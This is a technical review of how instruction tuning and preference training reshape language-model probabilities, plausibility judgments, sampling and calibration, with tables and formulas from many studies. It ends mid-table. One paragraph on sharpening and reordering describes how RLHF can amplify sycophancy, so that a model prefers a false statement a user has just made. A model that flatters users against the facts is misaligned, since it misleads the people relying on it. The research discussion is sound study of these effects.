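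Base and tuned models received the same four prompts. One showed both sentences and asked which was more plausible. The other three showed one sentence at a time. Two of these asked for a "Yes" or "No", one of them after defining plausibility, and the third asked for a rating from 1 to 7. The model generated the rating as a number, while scores for the other three prompts came from the probabilities it assigned to the possible answers.

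### The reversal in Mistral

The sentences about two people were the hardest because either person could be the tutor. Mistral's results on them follow, with standard errors of 2 to 3 points.

| Method | Base | Tuned | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| String probability | 82% | 73% | 50% |
| Choice between two sentences | 63% | 84% | 50% |
| Yes or no, with a definition | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Rating from 1 to 7 | 46% | 61% | 50% |
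| Yes or no | 14% | 46% | 25% |

With the choice prompt, the gap went from +19 points to −11. Better prompted answers account for 21 points of this 30-point change, and less accurate string probabilities account for the other 9. The split is nearly the same in log odds, where the change is 1.65 and prompting accounts for 68% of it instead of 70%.

Tuning is more likely to have made string probability a worse measure of the model's knowledge of which events are plausible than to have removed that knowledge. When prompted to choose the more plausible event, the tuned model was right on 84% of pairs, slightly more than the base model achieved by string probability.

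The reversal depends on the choice prompt, which was the best of the four. Averaged over the three prompts with a chance level of 50%, prompted accuracy rose from 53% to 65%, and the gap shrank from 29 points to 8 without changing sign. The rise in prompted accuracy accounts for only 12 of those 21 points.

The two yes-or-no prompts are nearly the same question, but after tuning, accuracy stayed at chance on one and rose well above chance on the other. For the plain question, chance is 25% because a pair counts as correct only when both answers are right, so the base model's 14% suggests a strong bias towards one answer. For the rating prompt, a pair counts as correct only when the plausible sentence gets the higher rating. Ties count as misses, so random ratings would be right about 43% of the time, and the base model's 46% is roughly chance.

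### Falcon, MPT and the easier sentences

Falcon and MPT performed at chance on all four prompts before and after tuning. Their accuracy gaps could therefore change only if the accuracy of string probability changed, and in most cases it changed little.

| Set | Mistral, base → tuned | Falcon, base → tuned | MPT, base → tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 82% → 73% | 79% → 74% | 71% → 71% |
| Person and thing | 95% → 93% | 97% → 94% | 93% → 93% |
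| Unusual object | 91% → 93% | 92% → 91% | 93% → 93% |

Three of the nine changes were statistically significant: Mistral's fall on two people, Falcon's fall on person and thing, and Mistral's rise on unusual objects. On average, scores fell by 2 points. Falcon's 3-point fall doubled its error rate from 3% to 6%. In log odds, that is a fall of about 0.7, larger than the 0.5 for Mistral's 9-point fall.

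On the sentences about two people, Falcon's gap narrowed from about 29 points to 24 only because its string probabilities got worse. The same thing happened with Llama 3.2 1B in the Ukrainian study described earlier.

These results also widen the range of plausible estimates of how much of the trend with model size comes from tuning. The estimate in the previous section assumed that tuning improves prompting relative to string probability by 0.85 in log odds, a figure from a single pair of models. On the hardest sentences, the corresponding figures are 1.65 for Mistral, 0.28 for Falcon and zero for MPT. Tuning would explain about half of the interaction between size and method that Song and colleagues found if Mistral were typical, and none of it if MPT were.

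It isn't clear why only Mistral benefited. Its base version was already above chance on the choice prompt, and Kauf and colleagues suggest that a model's pretraining or architecture may determine whether a prompt works after tuning. All three models date from 2023, and developers have improved their tuning methods since then. But string probability beat prompting in the smaller tuned models that Pasternak tested in 2026, so tuning doesn't guarantee good prompted answers in newer models either.

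### Active and passive sentences

Instruction tuning lowered string accuracy mainly on active sentences, such as "The nanny tutored the boy." The passive version, "The boy was tutored by the nanny," describes the same event, so if tuning had erased the information about nannies stored in a model, accuracy should have fallen on both forms.

Kauf and colleagues fitted a regression that predicts whether a judgment is correct from the model, the version (base or tuned) and the grammatical voice. Active voice was the reference category, so the coefficient of 0.36 for version (p < 0.001) measures the base models' advantage on active sentences. The interaction between version and voice was −0.37 (p < 0.01), so the advantage on passive sentences was practically zero (0.36 − 0.37 = −0.01).

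The regression pools all three models, so it doesn't show that each one follows this pattern. But it supports the view that tuning changed how string probability responds to the form of a sentence while leaving the model's knowledge of events largely intact. Kauf and colleagues don't identify a specific cause, but they point out that surface features irrelevant to plausibility influence string probabilities in general.

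Kauf, Chersoni and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing Plausibility Estimates in Base and Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models*, also attribute the tuned models' losses mainly to active sentences. Their paper is a short abstract by the same five researchers, who tested the same three pairs of models on the same sentences, so it isn't independent confirmation.

### Plausibility in context

In a second experiment, Kauf and colleagues tested sentences whose plausibility depends on what comes before them. "The girl had a little beak" is odd by itself but makes sense after "The girl dressed up as a canary for Halloween". An earlier study had collected human judgments for 100 such items. Kauf and colleagues compared these judgments with the log probability of the key word ("beak") and with the models' answers when asked whether the sentence made sense. Higher scores in this table mean a closer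 match with the human judgments.

| Method | Mistral, base → tuned | Falcon, base → tuned | MPT, base → tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the key word | 0.41 → 0.40 | 0.51 → 0.51 | 0.50 → 0.48 |
| Prompted answer | 0.06 → 0.30 | 0.04 → 0.22 | −0.05 → 0.13 |

The scale supposedly runs from 0 to 1, but one value is negative, so the scores are useful only for comparison with each other. Prompted answers moved closer to human judgments by about 0.2 in all three models, while the word probabilities hardly changed. The gap therefore narrowed almost entirely because prompted answers improved, even in Falcon and MPT. Word probabilities still matched human judgments more closely than prompted answers did in every model.

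Falcon and MPT may have improved here but not in the first experiment because the measures differ. Most base models favoured one answer regardless of the sentence. The tuned models varied their answers in roughly the way people did, though they still accepted too many implausible sentences. A similarity score can rise when a model's answers roughly follow people's, whereas accuracy on pairs rises only when the model gets more of the individual comparisons right.

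Tuning also made word probabilities slightly less sensitive to context. Kauf and colleagues measured how often "beak" was more probable after the sentence about the costume than after an unrelated sentence about the girl. Tuning lowered this rate from 97% to 90% in Mistral, from 98% to 96% in Falcon and from 99% to 95% in MPT. But when they used the probability of the whole sentence, the rate rose in Mistral and MPT and fell in Falcon. The test had 100 items, so each difference amounts to a handful of sentences.

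### Tuning compared with size

Tuning can also bring a model's output closer to human language use if the base model is good enough. In *Instruction tuning modulates discourse biases in language models* (2025), Kankowski, Solstad and colleagues tested this with German verbs that imply who caused an event. People usually continue "Mary fascinated Peter because" with something about Mary, and "Mary fascinated Peter and so" with something about Peter. With "admired", the pattern reverses.

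The researchers tested four pairs of base and tuned models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. Each model completed 6,080 sentences built from 38 verbs. For each verb, the researchers calculated how often continuations after "because" and after "and so" referred to the subject. In people, the correlation between these two rates is −0.94, so verbs that strongly favour the subject after one connective strongly favour the object after the other.

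| Model | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.07 | −0.16 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.09 | −0.72 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.08 | −0.74 |
| Mistral NeMo 12B | −0.73 | −0.92 |

Tuning brought the 3B model to about the level of the base 12B model, Mistral NeMo, though the two differ in training data as well as size. The tuned 1B model still showed no significant correlation.

A second experiment replaced the connective with a comma and measured how often the continuation explained the event. People gave an explanation 81% of the time, base models 15 to 17%, the tuned 1B model 12%, and the larger tuned models between 41% and 93%. Kankowski and colleagues conclude that pretraining must first teach a model the relevant classes of verbs, and that tuning can then strengthen the pattern.

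This conclusion is uncertain because only the tuned models received an instruction to continue the sentence. Some of the improvement could come from that instruction, and the 1B model may have followed it badly. The experiments also bear only indirectly on the accuracy gap, because they measured generated continuations. These are closer to string probability than to a prompted judgment, since the researchers searched for probable continuations and never asked the models to judge sentences.

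Tuning can bring a model's probabilities closer to people's judgments in one respect without improving them in general. It can also overshoot the human rate. After "admired" and "and so", people referred to the subject 77.7% of the time, while tuned Mistral NeMo did so 96.2% of the time. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) reports mixed results for Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. Base models were slightly better at choosing between "a" and "an", and tuned models were clearly better at choosing between "is" and "are" in sentences that required arithmetic. The paper attributes this to the first task's similarity to pretraining text and to mathematics being a focus of instruction tuning.

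### What tuning changes inside the network

*Instructions shape Production of Language, not Processing* (Waldis, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) looked inside the models for the effect of instruction tuning. As a model processes a text, each layer computes a list of numbers for every token. Researchers can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the correct judgment from these numbers. If the probe succeeds, the numbers contain information about the answer, whether or not the model uses it.

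Waldis and colleagues trained probes on models from the Llama 3.1, OLMo 2 and Qwen 2.5 families, using five yes-or-no tasks that included grammar and world knowledge. They compared the activations at the tokens of the sentence being judged with those at the tokens of the model's answer. They call these stages "processing" and "production", but acknowledge that token position separates them only approximately.

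Changing the prompt's form shifted probe accuracy by at most 0.7 points at the sentence and 2.2 points at the answer. Performance correlated with information at the answer (rank correlation of 0.62) but not with information at the sentence (−0.15).

Larger models contained more information at both positions, especially at the answer. From the smallest to the largest Qwen model, the information rose by 30% at the sentence and 46% at the answer. In OLMo 2, the increases were 20% and 30%. Tuning also substantially increased the information at the answer, but changed it little at the sentence.

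A prompted judgment is read from the model's answer, where both scale and tuning add the most information. This fits the accuracy gap, where most of the change comes from prompting. The explanation is incomplete because Waldis and colleagues didn't measure string probability. A probe can find the same information in the model's representation of a sentence before and after tuning, even if the tuned model converts it into different token probabilities. Their results are compatible with the fall in Mistral's string accuracy but don't explain it.

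The accuracy measure used by Waldis and colleagues also mixes judgment with format, because any reply other than a written "yes" or "no" counted as wrong. When they stopped the rest of the text from drawing on the instruction, accuracy fell by 58 points, from roughly 66% to 8%. Guessing between "yes" and "no" would have scored about 50%, so most replies were presumably neither. Probe accuracy at the answer fell by only 3 points. Waldis and colleagues acknowledge this confound. Some of the base models' disadvantage in written verdicts could also come from replies in the wrong form. Comparing the probabilities of the permitted answers, as Kauf and colleagues did for three of their prompts, avoids this problem.

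Waldis et al. and Kankowski et al. both connect their findings with the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that pretraining supplies nearly all of a model's knowledge and later training mostly changes how the model expresses it. Mistral's results fit this hypothesis well. Falcon and MPT show that tuning can also fail to bring that knowledge out, since their string probabilities were right on over 70% of the hardest pairs while their prompted answers stayed at chance.

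### Larger pairs

Comparisons that use both readings and isolate the effect of tuning are hard to find for models much larger than these. Song and colleagues tested such pairs but didn't separate tuning's effect on accuracy from that of size.

They do report one relevant result about string probability. They correlated the string preferences of different models and compared each correlation with a model's perfect correlation with itself. The correlation was significantly lower between a base model and its tuned version (p < 0.001), but not between models that differed only in the random seed used for pretraining (p = 0.27). Tuning may therefore change string preferences more than repeating the pretraining with the data in a different order. The evidence is indirect, because the repeated runs were all OLMo 2 models and the tuned pairs were all Qwen or Llama models. A change in preferences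 also doesn't necessarily make them less accurate.

At least some model families have suitable models for a larger test. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025), a benchmark of knowledge about real-world distributions, includes base and tuned versions of models up to Llama 3 70B. The tuned versions matched or outperformed their base models in every family, though all the models did poorly. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* notes that clean pairs of base and tuned models are harder to find at 70 billion parameters, where the available models have different tuning histories.

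The same study also uses a finer method than comparing two finished models. It subtracts the base model's weights $\theta_{\text{base}}$ from the tuned model's weights $\theta_{\text{tuned}}$ and adds back a fraction $\alpha$ of the difference:

$$\theta(\alpha) = \theta_{\text{base}} + \alpha\,(\theta_{\text{tuned}} - \theta_{\text{base}})$$

Setting $\alpha = 0$ gives the base model, $\alpha = 1$ gives the tuned one, and values in between give intermediate strengths of tuning. Measuring prompted and probability-based accuracy at each value would show whether prompted answers can improve before string probabilities get worse.

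## How preference training reshapes token probabilities

In the ideal case, a short formula describes how preference training changes a model's probabilities. Under this formula, training can push probabilities towards 0 and 1 while the better sentence of a minimal pair remains more probable, so accuracy measured by string probability doesn't change. Accuracy falls when training reverses correct preferences. On the limited evidence so far, training strengthens existing preferences more often than it reverses them, and supervised tuning has a similar effect.

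### The ideal solution

Preference training starts from a reference model. This is usually the model after supervised tuning, not the base model, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) explain in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the paper that introduced DPO. For a prompt $x$, the reference model gives each possible response $y$ a probability $p_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$. Training looks for new probabilities $p(y\mid x)$ that maximise

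$$\sum_y p(y\mid x)\,r(x,y) \;-\; b\sum_y p(y\mid x)\log\frac{p(y\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The first sum is the average reward, where $r(x,y)$ is the score of response $y$. In RLHF, the score comes from a reward model that developers fit to raters' choices. In reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards, it comes from a check, such as whether the answer to a maths problem is correct. The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as their probabilities differ more. The number $b$ sets the size of the penalty for moving away from the reference.

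At the optimum, shifting a little probability from one response to another gains nothing. The quantity $r(x,y) - b\log\frac{p(y\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$ must therefore be the same for every response. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives this with a Lagrange multiplier that keeps the probabilities summing to one. Solving for $p$ gives

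$$p(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,p_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/b\big)$$

where $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) interprets the formula as a form of Bayesian updating, with the reference model as the prior and the reward in the role of evidence.

For two responses A and B to the same prompt, $Z(x)$ cancels:

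$$\log\frac{p(A)}{p(B)} = \log\frac{p_{\text{ref}}(A)}{p_{\text{ref}}(B)} + \frac{r(A)-r(B)}{b}$$

Suppose A and B are the only possible responses, the reference model gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, their rewards differ by 0.2, and $b$ is 0.1. The reward difference divided by $b$ is 2, so the odds between A and B change by a factor of $e^2$, or about 7.4.

| | Probability of A | Probability of B |
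|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| After training, if A has the higher reward | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| After training, if B has the higher reward | 0.17 | 0.83 |

A reward difference of 0.2 is small. Reward models usually follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a rater prefers A over B is $1/(1+e^{-(r(A)-r(B))})$. A difference of 0.2 gives a probability of 55%. So training on a 55–45 split among raters has moved the model's split from 60–40 to 92–8.

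Lowering $b$ or repeating the training strengthens the effect. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that $k$ ideal rounds, each using the previous result as the new reference, equal one round with $b/k$. A second round in the example would change A's probability from 0.92 to 0.99, or from 0.17 to 0.03. As $b$ approaches zero, all the probability moves to the highest-reward responses that the reference model could produce.

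### Sharpening and reordering

Sharpening makes an existing preference stronger, while reordering reverses it. For a good sentence $S_1$ and a bad sentence $S_2$, both scored as responses to the same prompt, the formula becomes

$$\Delta_{\text{tuned}} = \Delta_{\text{ref}} + \frac{r(S_1)-r(S_2)}{b}$$

where $\Delta$ is the direct preference defined earlier, $\log P(S_1) - \log P(S_2)$. Accuracy on minimal pairs depends only on its sign. If both sentences have the same reward, the preference doesn't change at all. If the good sentence has the higher reward, a correct preference sharpens and a wrong one may even get corrected. A correct preference reverses only if the bad sentence's reward is higher by more than $b\,\Delta_{\text{ref}}$.

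Weak preferences are therefore the easiest to reverse. In the 60–40 example, $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$ is 0.41, so with $b = 0.1$ a reward difference of 0.05 in favour of B puts B ahead. With a $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$ of 5, the difference would have to exceed 0.5, which would require at least 62% of raters to prefer the bad sentence.

Raters have little reason to prefer "The keys to the cabinet is", so preference training should rarely reorder pairs that test grammar. The risk is greater when raters like something about the wrong sentence. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses how a bias among raters can produce a reward that favours agreement with the user. If a user has just claimed that Sydney is the capital of Australia, such a reward could make "The capital is Sydney" more probable than "The capital is Canberra". Weak preferences combined with rewards for style might explain the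 small losses in string accuracy on plausibility pairs in the previous section, but nobody has tested this.

Sharpening is guaranteed to preserve which of two sentences is more probable only if it applies to whole sentences. If tuning sharpens each next-token distribution separately, the order of the sentences can change even though the ranking of tokens within each distribution does not. For example, suppose two sentences start with different words, each with a probability of 0.5. In the first, the next word has a probability of 0.5 and a single competitor has the other 0.5. In the second, the next word has 0.45 and eleven competitors have 0.05 each. The first sentence is more probable, at 0.25 compared with 0.225. If every distribution is sharpened by squaring its probabilities and rescaling them to sum to one, the first sentence stays at 0.25, because its next word is still tied with its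 competitor, but the second rises to 0.44. This reversal can't happen when two sentences differ only in their last word.

### How far real training gets

Because developers can't sum over all possible responses to compute the ideal solution, they use algorithms that sample responses and adjust the model step by step. Many of these algorithms only approximate the objective above. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the reward model scores the finished response while the penalty is spread over its tokens. The formula therefore sets the ideal probability of the whole response, and the token probabilities change in whatever way produces it.

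*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained bigram models, which choose each token from the previous one alone, and rewarded them only for valid outputs. With $b = 0.02$, the trained models produced valid outputs 99.6% of the time, but those outputs varied very little. The models' total variation distance from the target distribution was 0.70. This distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities, and ranges from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). A different bigram model could get within 0.36 of the target, so the models' simplicity doesn't explain the whole distance.

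DPO skips the reward model and trains directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. In theory it has the same ideal solution as RLHF, which should rank the preferred response higher in most pairs. In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) tested four open models tuned by RLHF or DPO. The models gave the preferred response a higher length-adjusted probability in only 53–54% of pairs. The ideal solution would have reached 73–98%, taking the median over a range of values for $b$.

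Chen and colleagues then tracked three models with up to 7 billion parameters through DPO training. In the run they describe, when validation loss was at its lowest, the model had corrected less than 10% of the pairs it initially ranked wrongly. Most of the improvement came from sharpening, meaning wider margins on pairs the model already ranked correctly.

The DPO loss causes this because it depends on how far a pair's preference has moved from the reference model's, not on which response is more probable. The loss starts at 0.69 for every pair. If the reference model gives the rejected response a log probability $c$ higher than the chosen one's, the chosen response becomes more probable only when the loss for that pair falls below $\log(1+e^{-bc})$. With $b = 0.1$, that threshold is 0.64 for $c = 1$, 0.31 for $c = 10$ and 0.007 for $c = 50$. Training can reduce the average loss considerably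 without bringing the loss for a pair with $c = 50$ near its threshold.

That suggests DPO rarely overturns a strong preference, which is partly reassuring for minimal pairs. But the log probabilities of long responses can differ by tens of units, whereas those of the two sentences in a minimal pair usually differ much less, so their ranking is easier to reverse. Minimal pairs also don't appear in the preference data, so their probabilities change as a side effect of training on other text.

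### Where the probability moves

Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, used a task simple enough to measure directly how training changes an output's probability. They rewarded models for producing one exact line from a film, "life is like a box of chocolates you never know what youre gonna get". They estimated the line's probability from 10,000 samples before and after training.

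| Model | Before | After | Rise in log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% | 10.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% | 3.1 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% | 0.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% | – |

Under the ideal formula, the same reward and $b$ should raise the log odds by the same amount in every model that gives the line any probability. In practice, the model with the highest initial probability gained by far the most. Reinforcement learning can only reward responses that the model produces during training, and Qwen3-8B never produced the line.

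The line's starting probability determined whether Qwen3-8B learned it. When Clay and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on examples that included the line, the starting probability rose to 42.8%, and the same reinforcement learning then raised it to 100%. After they trained the other three models to avoid the line, all three failed to learn it.

A more detailed reward can get around this limit. When responses earned partial credit for resembling the line, Qwen3-1.7B reached nearly 50% instead of 10%. On a competition maths problem, a tuned Qwen2.5 7B model went from 3.9% correct to 10.2% with a reward for the final answer alone, and to 92.2% with credit for intermediate steps. Reinforcement learning can therefore move probability to responses that were initially very unlikely, as long as some attempts earn partial credit.

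### Describing a distribution and sampling from it

*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, a July 2026 study, shows extreme sharpening. The researchers asked GPT-4o to answer A with 70% probability and B with 30%. It answered A in all 200 calls. When they swapped the percentages, it answered B every time. When they asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, GPT-4o gave 42 in 78% of calls.

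GPT-4o could describe the same distributions well. Across five targets, its answers to single requests had an average total variation distance of 0.52 from the target. When it wrote out the distribution as a list of probabilities, the distance was 0.03.

Raising the sampling temperature, which flattens the next-token distribution, couldn't correct the answers. In the 70–30 task, the log probabilities of A and B should differ by 0.85, but they differed by almost 15. Reducing even a difference of 14 to 0.85 would require a temperature of about 17, but OpenAI allows at most 2.

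To find out where the problem arises, the researchers compared base and tuned models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The average distance rose from 0.19 to 0.34 in Llama 3.1, from 0.20 to 0.45 in Mistral and from 0.20 to 0.54 in Qwen2.5. Public descriptions of the tuned Mistral model mention supervised tuning but no RLHF, so preference training can't be the only cause. A version of Qwen2.5 with extensive further pretraining on code had a distance of 0.17, slightly better than the original base model's 0.20, so more training by itself doesn't explain the increase.

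For OLMo 2, the developers released a model from every stage of training.

| OLMo 2 after | Distance from target | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 0.236 | – |
| Supervised tuning | 0.321 | 0.085 |
| DPO | 0.411 | 0.090 |
| Reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards | 0.442 | 0.031 |

Supervised tuning accounts for about 40% of the total increase and the two later stages for the rest. Each stage builds on the one before, so these figures don't show what DPO would do to a base model or what reinforcement learning would do without DPO.

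The distances also help distinguish sharpening from reordering. A model that always gives the same answer has a distance of 1 minus that answer's target probability. The next table compares the distances for a model that always gives the most likely answer with those of two tuned models.

| Target | Always the likeliest answer | Tuned Qwen2.5 | Tuned Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five equally likely numbers | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
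| Fair coin | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| 70% and 30% | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 1 to 5 at 40, 10, 0, 10 and 40% | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| 50, 20, 10, 10 and 10% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.49 |

Qwen2.5 matches the first column throughout, so its errors look like pure sharpening. Sharpening alone can't explain tuned Mistral's 0.73 on the fourth target. Its answers overlap with the target by only 0.27, so at most 27% of them were 1 or 5, the two numbers that should have made up 80%. The rest were answers that the instruction had made rare or ruled out.

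These results apply most directly to verdict probabilities, because a verdict such as "Yes" or "1" is also a short chat answer. If tuning pushes a verdict's probability from 0.7 to nearly 1, the verdict stays the same, but its probability no longer shows how close the decision was. A later section covers the resulting loss of calibration. The study doesn't show that the wrong sentence gets the higher string probability more often after tuning. It tested no minimal pairs, and in most of its tasks the prompt stated the correct distribution.

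One part of the study compared two ways of using GPT-4o to predict how Americans had answered 100 opinion questions from Pew surveys. Having the model answer as 100 different people gave a distance of 0.46 from the real results, while asking it once for the overall distribution gave 0.22. This resembles the reversed form of the accuracy gap, because asking about the distribution gave a better estimate than the model's own pattern of answers.

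### Text outside the chat format

The formula applies to responses to the kinds of prompts that developers use in training. A sentence scored with no prompt before it isn't such a response, so neither the reward nor the penalty applies to it. Its probability still changes because the model uses the same weights for all text, but the formula can't be used to predict whether it rises or falls. Pasternak's direct scores treat the sentence as the assistant's reply, which is closer to the situation the formula describes.

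In the sampling study, the researchers also tested the tuned models in the format they used for base models, three worked examples followed by the question. In OLMo 2 after supervised tuning, the distance was 0.317 in this format and 0.321 in the chat format. In Qwen2.5, it was 0.459 in this format and 0.540 in the chat format, so about three quarters of the increase remained. Much of the effect therefore persists without the chat format, although these prompts still asked questions.

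The same experiment varied the strength of tuning by adding only part of the weight change, as described at the end of the previous section. With a quarter of the change, OLMo 2 was no further from the targets than its base version, but the distance in Qwen2.5 rose from 0.198 to 0.248. If some strength of tuning improves prompted answers without sharpening the probabilities, it would therefore have to be found separately for each model.

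The training prompts also affect how far the changes spread. Clay and colleagues trained OLMo 3 models with random rewards, which carry no information about quality. With 10,000 varied prompts, the supervised-tuned model's predictions became less certain in mathematics, coding and instruction following, and its scores collapsed on every benchmark they tracked. With 100 maths prompts, its predictions became slightly more certain in all three areas. Its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell from 86% to about 32%, while its scores for general knowledge and instruction following fell by only 2 or 3 points.

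In the narrow case, predictions outside mathematics became more certain with little loss of accuracy, while the maths answers became more certain and more often wrong. If real preference training works similarly, the largest changes should occur in text that resembles the training prompts and responses. But developers don't use random rewards on purpose, so the experiment is better evidence of where changes can spread than of how large they normally are.

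### Reading times

Human reading times provide a test on ordinary text. In *Psychometric Predictive Power of Large Language Models*, Kuribayashi, Oseki and Baldwin (2023) used 26 models to predict how long people spend on each word. One dataset came from eye tracking and the other from readers who revealed the words at their own pace. The researchers measured how much a model's surprisal improved predictions based on word length and frequency. They also tried two forms of entropy, which measures the model's uncertainty before it sees the next word.

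Tuning made ordinary text less probable in most of the models. For Llama 2 7B, it raised perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well, from 76 to 153 on the eye-tracking texts. This means the probability of each word fell by half on average. Minimal-pair accuracy could still stay the same if both sentences in a pair lost about the same amount of probability.

Across all models, measures and datasets, the tuned models predicted reading times worse than their base versions in 19 of 34 comparisons and better in 15. With surprisal alone, they did better in 8 of 14. Llama 2 and the GPT-3.5 models tended to get worse with tuning, and the Falcon models somewhat better. Kuribayashi and colleagues suggest RLHF may explain this difference, because Falcon had only supervised tuning. But text-davinci-002, which also had only supervised tuning, did worse than the GPT-3 model they compared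 it with.

They found a more consistent deficit in tuned models when they compared models with equal perplexity. Among base models, those with higher perplexity predict reading times better, which is why small models predict them better than large ones. Tuning raised perplexity without the expected improvement in predicting reading times, and 32 of the 34 results for tuned models fell below the trend for base models. This standard is demanding because a tuned model meets it only by predicting human reading better after tuning has made it worse at predicting text. The mixed results of the direct comparisons are more useful for someone choosing between a base model and its tuned version.

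Prompting didn't make up for the loss. Kuribayashi and colleagues placed instructions before each text, such as a request to complete the sentence in the simplest possible grammar, and measured the word probabilities again. Some instructions helped, mainly with the entropy measures, and requests for simple language worked better than requests for complex language. Still, 448 of 468 results fell below the trend for base models, and no prompted model did better than the best small base models, such as the smallest GPT-2.

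They also asked six tuned models to rank the words of a sentence by reading difficulty. The average correlation between these rankings and actual reading times was between −0.04 and 0.12, compared with 0.16 to 0.32 for the same models' surprisal. In these models, all from 2023 or earlier, probabilities still predicted reading times better than prompted rankings did, even after tuning had altered the probabilities.

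## Token confidence against stated confidence in tuned models

Preference training tends to push a model's token probabilities too close to 0 and 1. Dividing the log odds by a constant corrects much of this overconfidence, but it can't restore a ranking that training has changed. In several chat models from 2023, the percentages a model wrote out matched its accuracy better than the frequencies of its sampled answers did, but the written percentages weren't always better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

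Token confidence is the probability a model assigns to its own answer, such as the letter "B" or the word "Yes". Stated confidence is a number or phrase that the model writes, such as "80%" or "very likely". For short answers, token confidence is what earlier sections called a verdict probability, and stated confidence is a kind of written verdict. Both differ from string probability, which is the probability a model assigns to the text being judged.

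### Calibration and ranking

A model is calibrated if 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right, and likewise at every other level. To measure how far a model is from this, researchers sort its answers into bins by confidence. They then compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average difference, weighted by the size of the bins:

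$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

Here $N$ is the number of answers and $B_m$ is the set of answers in bin $m$. An ECE of 0.1 means that confidence and accuracy differ by 10 percentage points on average. The value depends on the choice of bins, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, so figures from different papers are only roughly comparable.

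A model can be well calibrated even if its confidence doesn't show which answers are wrong. Suppose a model gives every answer a confidence of 70% and is right 70% of the time. Its ECE is zero, but its confidence doesn't help users decide which answers to check. Another model, also right 70% of the time, gives 99% to all its right answers and 98% to all its wrong ones. If both values fall in the same bin, its ECE is 0.29, but a threshold between 98% and 99% would separate the right answers from the wrong ones.

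The usual measure of ranking is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 0.5 for the model that always gives 70% and 1 for the other model. An overseer needs good ranking to decide which outputs a person should look at first, and good calibration to estimate how many errors remain among those it passes.

### Calibration and size in base models

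In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested four Anthropic base models, with 800 million to 52 billion parameters, on a large collection of multiple-choice questions. To measure calibration, they compared the probability a model assigned to each option's letter with how often that option was correct. Calibration improved with model size in almost all cases, and also when the prompt included worked examples.

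The results depended on the format. When Kadavath and colleagues replaced one option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration got worse, and even the largest model chose that option too rarely. When they asked a model, without worked examples, whether one of its own answers was true, the probability it assigned to "true" was typically close to 50% and poorly calibrated.

Later work casts doubt on the effect of size. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) measured confidence over the meanings of a model's freely written answers instead of over option letters. Measured this way, calibration among base models didn't depend significantly on size, and even models with a billion parameters or fewer were well calibrated. The results may differ from the earlier ones because answering by letter is an extra task that small models handle badly, but this is only a guess, since the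 two studies also used different models and questions.

*Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) suggests that scale may improve calibration, though the two models compared here, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, differ in much more than size. On practice material for the US medical licensing exam, GPT-4's answers with an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time, while GPT-3.5's answers with a similar probability were right only 55% of the time.

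### What tuning does to token confidence

OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023) found that RLHF worsened the calibration of the model's probabilities. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian et al., 2023) found that Llama 2 70B's log probabilities were also generally worse calibrated in the chat version than in the base version.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* compares the tuning stages of one 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. The version with DPO was significantly miscalibrated, while the base model and the version with only supervised tuning were better calibrated. This is because pretraining and supervised tuning use a loss that is lowest when the model's probabilities match the real frequencies, but DPO uses a loss without this property. Supervised tuning isn't always harmless, though, as the OLMo 2 results in the previous section showed.

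Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, trained copies of the tuned model Qwen3-4B on identical data with supervised tuning, DPO or GRPO (a form of reinforcement learning). The data covered seven benchmark tasks. They measured confidence as the probability of the chosen label on classification tasks, and as the probability of "Yes" on the others when they asked the model whether its answer was correct. The last column of the table divides ECE by the error rate. A model that was always 100% confident would score 1, because its ECE would equal its error rate.

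| Qwen3-4B | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | ECE ÷ error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
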